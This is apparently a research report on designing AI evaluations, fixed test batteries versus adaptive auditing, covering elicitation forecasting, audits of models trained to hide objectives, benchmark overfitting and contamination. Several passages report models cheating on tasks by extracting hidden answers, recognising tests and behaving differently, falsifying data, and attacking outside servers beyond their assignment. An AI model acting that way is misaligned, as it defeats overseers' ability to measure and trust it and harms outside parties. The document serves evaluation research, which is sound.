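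Research on image classifiers suggests that standard tests can miss failures. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 published defences meant to keep classifiers accurate on deliberately altered images. When they tailored tests to each defence, accuracy fell well below the published figure for all 13. In this field, an "adaptive" attack is one designed around a particular defence, usually with full knowledge of the defence and the model's weights. The tester has that knowledge before sending any query, then searches for an altered image step by step, so the result combines the effects of access and adaptation.

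### Forecasting from a fixed sample

The best case for a fixed design comes from Jones and colleagues, who extrapolate elicitation probabilities (each prompt's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour) from a small random sample to much heavier use. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the sample.

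1. Convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores. For each, calculate the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to a share of 1/n.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values. For many distributions, the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises, so a plot of its logarithm against the threshold is roughly a straight line. In the earlier example, k is about 0.18 and the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 1.7%, but if k were 0.10, the forecast would be 0.3%. A line fitted to ten points can easily be off by that much, because another random sample would have a different top ten.

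#### How large the errors are

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 prompts. Of these forecasts, 86% of those for dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten. Across all sample sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the earlier figure of 72% within a factor of ten, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These large misses were mostly on tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

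A simpler method fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts. Its estimates were off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and they were too low 72% of the time, about twice as often as with the method based on the top ten. The scores of typical prompts therefore seem to be of little use for predicting extreme ones.

The method is most useful when the sample contains no failures. After 1,000 prompts without one, the rule of three gives only an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of prompts that are failures. Jones and colleagues instead estimated how many prompts exceed a given elicitation probability when none in the sample had done so. With 1,000 prompts, their estimates were off by a factor of about six on average, while those from the bell curve were off by a factor of more than 1,000.

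In a test that used only sampled responses, Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average, and 75% correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half. So the method still works when the evaluator sees only responses, but it needs many responses per prompt. They suggest reducing the total by ending sampling early for prompts that are unlikely to be among the riskiest, which would make an otherwise fixed design partly adaptive.

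They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job. When no system prompt in the sample had made the unwanted choice more likely than not, modelling the extremes gave an average error of 0.14, slightly lower than the bell curve's 0.18.

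#### Forecasting or searching

A forecast can also guide a later search. Jones and colleagues considered a tester with a fixed budget who can generate prompts with a cheap model or a better one that costs 10 to 100 times as much. The tester tries a sample from each, forecasts which will produce the riskier prompt, and spends the rest of the budget on that model. This plan picked the right model 63% of the time, whereas always picking the same model would have been right at most 54% of the time. When the outcomes differed by a factor of more than 100, the plan was right 79% of the time.

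The experiments don't compare forecasting with a guided search that uses the same number of responses. Jones and colleagues argue that both methods can mislead. A search may find a failure so rare that it would never occur in use, or miss a common one by trying the wrong kinds of prompt. The forecast avoids both problems if the sample represents actual use and the trend continues. They tested forecasts only for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the sample contained, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation.

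### Audits with a planted answer

Nobody has a complete list of the hidden behaviours in most language models, so an evaluator can't tell how many a search has missed. Researchers therefore train a behaviour into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from a flawed reward system and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered it. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This suggests that access explains the difference, but four teams with different skills are too few to be sure.

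In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such audits repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from fictional documents describing it. Each version was then trained, by one of two methods, not to admit to its behaviour.

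The auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens during its investigation and then had to name ten possible behaviours. An audit succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools, or 896 per set.

| Tools available to the auditor | Successful audits |
|---|---:|
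| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and other ways of sampling text, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversation and the same ways of sampling, with batches of varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Conversation and summaries from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |

The batches made the largest difference. With one call, the auditor could have another model write 20 or 100 varied prompts, run them all, and return the responses. The auditor could also include a hint about what to try, so it could use the results of one batch to plan the next. The 25,000-token limit applied only to the auditor's own writing. At 100 tokens per prompt, it could write at most 250 prompts itself, whereas three large batches would return 300 responses for very little writing. The gain therefore comes at least partly from sending more, and more varied, queries.

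Isolating the gain from adaptation would require comparing one large batch with a sequence of smaller ones that total the same number of responses, and the table doesn't include this comparison. It does show that freedom to adapt helps an auditor little if it doesn't explore widely. In two thirds of the audits that offered single text completions, the auditor never used them, although batches of completions reliably revealed many of the behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may make the batch results look somewhat better than they would on new models.

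#### When a response pointed to the next question

Adaptation did help the auditor find one behaviour. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor limited to ordinary conversation rarely found this, because it had no reason to mention Anthropic. When the auditor had the model write messages as if it were the user, many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

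This is the pointer structure from the proofs, where an early answer shows which later question matters. A fixed battery could find the same behaviour by naming many employers, but only if its author thought of employers as a possible trigger. After finding the behaviour, an evaluator can add a check for it to every future battery.

Clues don't help if the auditor misreads them. In one case, a model became more enthusiastic as conversations went on. The summaries described this directly, but the auditor took it for excessive agreement with the user and gave the wrong answer.

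#### What access to the model's internals added

Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the auditor tools that read or changed the model's internal activations. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker of the two methods used to discourage confessing. The rate was almost unchanged on models trained with example conversations and the same method, and the tools made the auditor slightly worse on models trained with the stronger method.

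Even in the best case, batches of prompts did better than access to activations. This conflicts with the simplest reading of the audit by Marks and colleagues, but their successful teams also had the training data, which the automated auditor did not. Batches of text completions may have partly substituted for that data. They succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, perhaps because a model continuing plain text tends to reproduce the kind of document it was trained on.

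This advantage largely disappeared on the most difficult models, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and had been trained more strongly against confessing. With these models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the results worse. Behaviours that arise naturally may be even harder to find because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, narrow training like theirs can leave traces that a more gradual process would not.

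#### False alarms

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models. A person working with an automated agent correctly identified three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag either of the two harmless models.

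Two benign models are too few to rule out frequent false alarms. If each had a 75% chance of triggering one, there would still be about a 6% chance that neither did. Three successes out of three are compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The saboteur models also had no training in concealment, so the result applies to models that don't try to hide their aims.

### Automated auditors

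The summaries in the *AuditBench* experiment came from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, holds long conversations with the model under test and another scores the transcripts. A researcher writes a short instruction for each conversation, such as a scenario in which an AI model discovers wrongdoing at the company it works for. The auditor plays the user, invents the results of any tools the tested model calls, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.

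If one conversation counts as one query, Petri's list of instructions is a fixed battery. But Petri is adaptive within each instruction, because its auditor can see a response, return to an earlier point in the conversation, and choose a new query by changing its next message.

In the first published run, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 instructions and five auditors, or 555 conversations per model. The models deceived users, undermined oversight, cooperated with misuse and reported supposed wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Some tried to report a company even when its "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. After reading one model's transcripts, researchers identified four factors that might influence such reporting and tested them in controlled experiments.

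Anthropic says that adapting to responses allows much more thorough exploration than static tests. The findings alone can't confirm this, because a fixed set of conversations of the same length might have found the same behaviours. The *AuditBench* results show how much an audit's success depends on the list of instructions. For each model, Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 default instructions three times and gave the auditor summaries of the 50 most concerning or unusual conversations. The summaries raised the number of successful audits from 17 to 41 out of 64 on models that agreed with users even when the users were wrong, but lowered it from 60 to 37 on models that withheld information to protect animals.

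The default instructions mostly concerned sabotage in high-stakes situations. Auditors that read the summaries often then looked for similar behaviour, and sent the model only about a third as many prompts of their own. A broad first round can therefore narrow the second if the evaluator treats the first round's findings as a list of everything worth checking.

An earlier automated auditor had more success with many simultaneous conversations. It found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds in parallel, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Simultaneous conversations can't build on each other's results, so this again suggests that breadth accounts for much of what automated auditors find.

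#### Measuring a behaviour after finding it

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) addresses a narrower task. The researcher names a behaviour, and the tool generates many scenarios that might bring it out, runs a conversation for each, and reports the share of conversations in which the behaviour was clearly present. An auditor still replies to the model during a conversation, but it doesn't go back and try another branch. Since the tool writes the scenarios before the conversations start, the set is a fixed battery of interactive tasks.

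To check Bloom, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give models ten unusual behaviours and compared each with the same model without the prompt. With 50 conversations per model, Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. Bloom's success rates aren't comparable with those of the planted-behaviour audits, because Bloom's user specifies what to look for, and working that out is usually the hard part of an audit.

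Gupta and colleagues recommend finding behaviours with Petri, then measuring them with Bloom. Anthropic has since combined the two in Petri 3.0 and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit.

### From failures found to a failure rate

A search that works well finds many more failures than ordinary use would. Suppose 1% of a model's conversations in ordinary use are risky. The model fails in 10% of those and in 0.01% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is about 0.11%. An auditor that has learned to test only the risky kind will see a failure rate of 10%, about 91 times the rate in ordinary use.

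Scores from automated auditors have the same problem. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that absolute scores depend on how many of its 181 instructions could plausibly bring out the behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". When its developers made opportunities for misconduct less obvious, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, apparently because some of them missed the opportunities. Results also depend on the auditor. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on models with a growing enthusiasm, the altered and ordinary models differed by about one point on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 was the auditor, compared with about six points for other auditors.

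Researchers can still use such scores to compare models that face the same instructions and auditor. In January 2026, for example, Grok 4 deceived users more than any other model that Anthropic tested with Petri 2.0. But a different set of scenarios could produce a different ranking.

#### Importance weighting

An evaluator who knows how the search chose its inputs can correct for it by reweighting the results, as when evaluating for many environments at once. If an input has probability p in use and q in the test, a failure on it counts p/q times. For this to work, every input on which the model can fail must have some chance of being selected.

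In the example, suppose the evaluator tests 500 risky conversations and 500 others. Each failure in a risky conversation gets a weight of 1%/50% = 0.02, and each failure in the others gets a weight of 99%/50% = 1.98. The evaluator expects about 50 failures in the risky conversations, which add 0.10 percentage points to the estimate, and 0.05 in the others, which add 0.01 points. The total is 0.11%, which is the correct rate. A plain random sample would need about 5,100 conversations to have the same typical error.

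Most such tests contain no failures outside the risky kind, so the estimate is usually slightly too low. About 5% contain at least one such failure, and a single one nearly triples the estimate, so an evaluator shouldn't neglect inputs that seem safe. Uesato and colleagues show that the error is smallest when the test draws inputs in proportion to p · √f, where f is the chance of failure on an input. In the example, only 24% of the test inputs would then be of the risky kind.

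They used this weighting to estimate the failure rates of their simulated agents, aiming to be within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability. This took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. The reduction for the humanoid was a factor of 34, compared with 3,100 for finding one failure. Testing only the riskiest starting conditions can be enough to find a single failure, but estimating a rate requires accounting for all the conditions in which the agent fails.

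The estimates also helped to choose between agents. Among 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training, random testing found no failure in 36, so it couldn't show which of these was safest. Weighted testing selected a version that was more than three times as reliable.

If the predictor misses some failures, the weighted estimate will often be too low until the test happens to include one. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running a random test, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and using the random test's estimate if it finds several failures.

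#### Correcting an adaptive choice

The weights above assume that q stays the same throughout. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) study evaluations in which the evaluator chooses which test items to label during the evaluation. They show how to remove the bias this choice introduces while also reducing random error.

A simple version of the correction works for a pool of N items. Suppose the items tested so far contain A failures. The evaluator picks the next item with a known probability q among the untested ones, and records L = 1 for a failure and L = 0 for a pass. The estimate of the failure rate at this step is

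(A + L/q)/N.

The evaluator counts each failure already found once, then adds the new result divided by q, the item's chance of selection. On average, this second term equals the number of failures among the untested items. For example, suppose the first item tested from a pool of 1,000 looked suspicious, had a 10% chance of selection, and failed. Dividing 1 by 0.1 gives an estimate of 10 failures, or 1% of the pool, whereas the uncorrected failure rate would be 100%. The evaluator then averages the estimates from all the steps.

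Each step's estimate is correct on average whatever the earlier responses were, so the evaluator can use those responses to choose the next item. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) recommends this over choosing all the items in advance, because earlier results show where the model is likely to be wrong. The correction works only if the evaluator gives every untested item some chance of selection at every step and records that chance.

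Automated auditors don't meet these conditions. When a language model invents a scenario, nobody knows how likely it was to invent that one or how often similar ones occur in use, so p/q can't be calculated. Making the scenarios more realistic doesn't supply these numbers. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how hard the audits are to distinguish from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which the models cheated on tasks didn't change significantly. The cheating rate therefore doesn't seem to depend much on that kind of realism, but it was still measured only on tasks that the auditor chose.

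An evaluator with a log of real conversations can estimate how often a behaviour occurs by sampling test prompts from the log. The evaluator can use the auditor's findings to choose which prompts to sample more often, then correct for that choice using the recorded sampling probabilities. The estimate applies only to the kinds of prompt in the log.

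## Observations of developers and models that adapt to the tests

An evaluator can correct for choosing tests adaptively only if the system would respond the same way outside the evaluation. The proofs about numbers of queries make the same assumption and also treat the system as fixed before the first test. In practice, developers change their models after seeing earlier scores, and some models recognise tests or find ways around them.

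### Asking one battery many questions

A developer who scores a model on a benchmark, changes the model and scores it again is using a fixed battery adaptively. The items stay the same, but each new model depends on the earlier scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began the systematic study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). They pointed out that standard statistical theory assumes analysts choose all their hypotheses before they see any data.

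Suppose a battery consists of n = 1,000 random items, and a developer scores T = 100 models on it. If the developer settled on all 100 models in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ every score is within

√(ln(2T/δ)/(2n))

of the model's true accuracy. For δ = 0.05, this is 6.4 percentage points. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the formula and warns that it fails when each model depends on the previous one's score. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), the error can then be of order √(T/n), or about 32 points here. This figure comes from an attack that Blum and Hardt (2015) describe in *The Ladder*. For yes/no items, a simple version works as follows.

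1. Submit 100 lists of random answers. Each list has a true accuracy of 50%, but its score is typically off by 1 or 2 points.
2. Reverse all the answers in every list that scored below 50%. On average, each list now agrees with the hidden answers on about 51.3% of the items.
3. For each item, take the answer that most of the lists give, and submit the result as a new list.

The new list scores about 60%, although the method would be right only half the time on new items. With 1,000 random lists instead of 100, the score would be about 79%. The order of √(T/n) omits a constant factor, about a third for this attack, so the error for 100 lists is 10 points rather than 32. The first 100 lists don't depend on any score, so a single adaptive step is enough to cause the error.

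If an organiser drew a fresh battery for every model, keeping all 100 scores within 5 points would take about 166,000 items, compared with 1,659 for one battery and models chosen in advance. Adding random noise to the reported scores requires fewer items. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains that, in the worst case, this allows quadratically more adaptive questions than reporting exact scores. Dwork and colleagues proved that n items can support a number of adaptive questions that grows exponentially with n, but *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) cites later proofs of statistical and computational barriers to preventing false findings.

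Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it clearly beats the same developer's previous best. If the best score so far is 50% and the required margin is 5 points, a random list passes less than once in 1,000 attempts, so the attacker learns almost nothing. A developer with several accounts can get around part of this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when one participant holds M accounts, a Ladder leaderboard needs on the order of M/ε³ items, up to logarithmic factors, to keep the error within ε.

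### Why older benchmarks held up

Overfitting on older public benchmarks was much smaller than the attack would allow. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared scores from about a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle with scores on fresh items from the same source. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that they found little evidence of overfitting.

Other researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11–14% on the new ImageNet set, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the fall to differences between the old and new images. Models that did better on the old images also tended to do better on the new ones. If developers had raised scores only by fitting their models to the old test set, the higher-scoring models should have lost their advantage on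 the new one.

One explanation is that developers mostly keep changes that improve the score and ignore the rest, which reveals less about the hidden answers than an attacker's queries would. Their models also make many of the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance. On 1,000 items, two models with 80% accuracy and unrelated mistakes typically differ by chance by about 1.8 points. If exactly one of the two is right on only 5% of the items, the chance difference is about 0.7 points. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that overfitting is harder when each item has many possible answers. A random guess among 1,000 image labels is almost always wrong, so its score contains little information.

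These results are reassuring about developers who see only scores, but they don't cover developers whose training data contain the test items, which can easily happen when the data come from the public web.

### Memorised and faulty items

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems reported in public Python projects. The model has to change the code to solve each one, and hidden tests check the result. The benchmark was a standard measure of coding ability until OpenAI stopped reporting it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

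OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details that the description didn't mention, so correct solutions could fail. In 26 others, the tests checked for extra functions that the description left out. If no model could solve those 82 problems legitimately, the highest possible score on the benchmark would be 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

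Some models had also seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter with a particular name, which the model linked in its reasoning to a later release of the software.

OpenAI used an adaptive evaluation to look for more cases of contamination. It gave GPT-5 the solution to each problem and up to 15 turns to get another model to reproduce what it had memorized. GPT-5 could change its approach after each turn, and a third model checked that GPT-5 hadn't disclosed the solution. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview all reproduced the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI published examples but not the share of problems affected, so the audit shows that contamination exists but not how much it raised the scores.

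Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, where its probe had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. Part of the rise may reflect real progress, since models improved on many other tests over the same period.

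Fixed public batteries suffer most from contamination because anybody can copy them into training data. Choosing items adaptively from the same public bank doesn't help, since the model has memorised them whatever order they come in. An evaluator who writes new prompts during the test avoids this problem, but can still lose the advantage if the developer trains against the same evaluator. OpenAI, for example, trains its models against automated attackers and holds some attackers back for testing.

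### Models that cheat on a task

A model can also raise its score by cheating during the test. METR (2026), an institute that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it designed its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

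The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting a cheated task as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success measures something other than the intended skill. Leaving it out removes several of the longest tasks, which matter most for estimating a long time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. 270 hours is therefore far outside the range that METR tested.

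METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

An evaluator who finds a loophole can remove some of this ambiguity by closing it and giving the model the same task again. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. It found 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways, blocked the leaks and repeated those questions. The model got eight of them right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had counted all 11 as failures, the score would have fallen by about 0.9 percentage points instead of 0.24.

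The fixed list of questions stayed useful because Anthropic could change the test conditions after seeing the responses. But developers can make such repairs only if they detect the cheating, and METR warns that a model with fewer visible faults may have learned to hide its faults.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell the two apart. Each model answered several questions about where each of 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of ordinary use came from, and a transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The paper reports the AUROC, which is the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random transcript of ordinary use (0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition). It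 ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised tests better than that company's older models.

The researchers regard these figures as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked, if the models answer honestly. The scores also depended on which model had written the transcript, which accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores for ordinary use.

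#### Fixed items and multi-turn probing

There seems to be no experiment that gives a model the same scenarios both as fixed items and through an adaptive auditor. The nearest evidence is a comparison in *EvalDetectBench* of 12 fixed benchmarks and one that uses the automated auditor Petri. The table shows how often three models' answers identified a transcript as a test, averaged over the questions.

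| Model | Petri | Least recognised fixed set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97% | 98% |

Averaged over the three models, Petri had the lowest recognition rate of the 13 benchmarks, at 83%, but three fixed sets were at 84%. The two most recognisable were at 100%. A one-point difference means little with about 50 transcripts per model for Petri and about 20 for most other benchmarks. The benchmarks also cover different subjects, so we can't conclude that adaptive conversations are harder to recognise.

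The origin of the tests seems to matter more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests of the company's flagship model, describes a fixed battery drawn from real use, with 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI staff. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn and had the new model write that turn again, while another model simulated the results of its actions. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations.

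In six artificial environments built by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, the rate was 41.1%, and it rose to 50.6% when the model reasoned for longer. The measurements for the fixed battery and for these environments may use different standards for what counts as awareness, but the large gap between them suggests that a fixed battery drawn from real use can be harder to recognise as a test than a scenario designed to provoke misconduct.

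#### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

Reasoning transcripts probably understate models' awareness of being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau studied six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). A simple measurement of each model's internal activations separated test prompts from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of honesty tests showed no sign of awareness. The internal signal for a prompt was also a poor predictor of whether the model would mention a test.

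Part of that signal may come from the format of the prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova showing that common methods of this kind mainly detect whether a prompt looks like a benchmark question or a chat message. There was still a signal of a test in a design that separates format from purpose, so format doesn't explain all of the signal.

#### Effects on behaviour

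Recognition biases the results only if the model acts on it. The most direct comparison between types of evaluation comes from an Anthropic test of Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested. Some kinds of misconduct, such as cooperation with harmful instructions, then became modestly more common in the company's automated audits, while results on other evaluations changed little. The automated, multi-turn audits therefore seem to have been more biased in this case, though the other evaluations may have covered behaviour less sensitive to awareness of being tested.

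Comparisons between models can hold even when the models are sometimes aware of being tested. In OpenAI's simulation, a monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, which is 53% fewer for Astra. When OpenAI considered only tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, the difference was 57%. This restriction doesn't correct for awareness that the models didn't mention.

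Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went beyond its assignment and attacked outside targets. It often considered that the environment might be a simulation, so it may have thought the attacks would harm nobody. AISI doesn't know how much this influenced Astra's actions, and notes that in earlier incidents other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated.

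In the extreme case, a model recognises every test and misbehaves only in ordinary use. No black-box evaluation, fixed or adaptive, can then reveal the misbehaviour. OpenAI suggests treating an evaluation in which a model reasons about being graded much like one whose items were in the model's training data.

### Where the findings in system cards come from

The Astra card reports both fixed and adaptive evaluations, but most of its rates come from fixed sets of tasks or environments. The table shows how often the models misbehaved or an attack on them succeeded.

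| Test | Source of the tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Serious misconduct in coding tasks | Past tasks from OpenAI's staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Working around a warning | Written after Astra's training | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits server in hard hacking tasks | Written after a real incident | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following malicious instructions hidden in a document or website, within 15 attempts | Attacks collected in earlier contests | 27.0% | 8.5% |
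| Falsifying data in a simulated research task | Apollo's test environment | 36% | 0.17% |

The first row is the closest to a rate in actual use, at least inside OpenAI. No case reached the monitor's highest severity level, misconduct as part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, the true rate of such misconduct is below about 0.006% for tasks like these, if the monitor would notice it and the model behaves the same way in the simulation as in actual use.

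The other rows come from situations that testers designed or selected to provoke misconduct, so they can be used to compare the two models but not to estimate everyday risk. Apollo says that Astra's low rates provide little evidence about its alignment, because the model recognised so many of the tests and Apollo had only three days.

OpenAI used both a fixed and an adaptive evaluation to test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The fixed evaluation uses prompts that automated attackers developed against earlier GPT models. In the adaptive evaluation, attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the model has a 99% chance of resisting one attempt but only a 37% chance of resisting 100. The adaptive result therefore depends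 on how many attempts the attackers make as well as on the model.

The fixed set favours the new model for a different reason. Suppose an old and a new model are equally robust, and each fails on a different, random 1% of prompts. If the testers keep only prompts that defeated the old model, it will score 0% and the new one about 99%. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores are expected because the attackers targeted them. Evaluators can use a fixed battery built from an adaptive search to check whether known failures have gone away, but they can't use it to compare the new model fairly with the one that was searched.

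Several of the most alarming behaviours in the card were discovered outside planned testing. OpenAI built the test with the off-limits server after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while working on similar problems. AISI based its hacking exercises on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. The testers made these tests repeatable and varied the conditions. For example, when AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, attacks fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500.

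Anthropic's recent system cards divide the work in a similar way. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic based its main alignment conclusion on an automated behavioural audit, while its findings on malicious use and hidden instructions came from a suite of separate evaluations. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its conclusions on hacking ability came from a suite of named benchmarks. System cards rarely give the number of queries behind each finding, so readers can't tell from them which approach finds more problems for the same effort.

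### Secret, refreshed and random batteries

A secret battery prevents developers from training on the items by accident. OpenAI recommends privately written tests, and password protection for any that evaluators publish. But secrecy makes faults harder to find, because outsiders can't examine the items. Secrecy is also hard to maintain with black-box access, since an evaluator who uses the developer's service sends the developer every prompt. Even if the items stay secret, each published score reveals a little about them, as the attack with random answers shows.

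An evaluator can limit this by replacing the items regularly. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, advises competition organisers to keep several test sets and retire one after each round, so that developers can then use it for practice. But new items may be harder or easier than the old ones, as happened with ImageNet, so the evaluator should run some older models on both sets before comparing scores over time.

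Drawing items at random helps if the pool is much larger than the battery. Suppose 1,000 items from a pool of 100,000 have leaked into a model's training data. If those are the 1,000 items in a fixed battery, the score may be worthless. A random draw of 1,000 items from the pool would contain about ten leaked ones, which could raise the score by only about 1 percentage point. The evaluator has to draw the items after the developer finishes the model, and a developer with access to the whole pool can still train on all of it.

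None of these measures stops a model from cheating or recognising that it is being tested. New items in the same exam-like format may be as recognisable as the old ones. Drawing tests from records of real use makes them harder to recognise, but these records contain only situations that have already occurred, and outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to use them.

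## How to divide a test budget between fixed and adaptive testing

An evaluator can use a budget of test runs for a random sample, a guided search or both, and can decide most of the split by answering six questions in order.

1. What does the evaluator want to know? A random sample suits an average score or a failure rate. Adaptive choice can help to find a threshold, the worst category or an unknown kind of failure.
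2. Do responses show where to look next? A hesitant refusal can be a clue, and so can reasoning in which the model considers a forbidden step. If every pass looks the same, 1,000 adaptive runs find a hidden failure no more often than a good list of 1,000.
3. How many outcomes or categories are there? In the earlier example of 100 categories with one close rival, dropping the clear losers reduced 40,000 runs to about 1,400. With three categories, the same calculation gives 1,200 and about 800, which may not be worth an extra round.
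4. How many rounds is there time for? Two to four often give most of the saving, whereas 1,000 one-hour runs in sequence would take six weeks.
5. Must the results be comparable across models? If so, the models need either the same items or a calibrated scale that puts different items in the same units.
6. Could the developer or the model have adapted to the tests? This mostly affects which items to use, since neither a fixed nor an adaptive design protects against it by itself.

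| Wanted | Circumstances | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Average score or failure rate | One known kind of use | One round of random items, with a valid stopping rule if runs are expensive |
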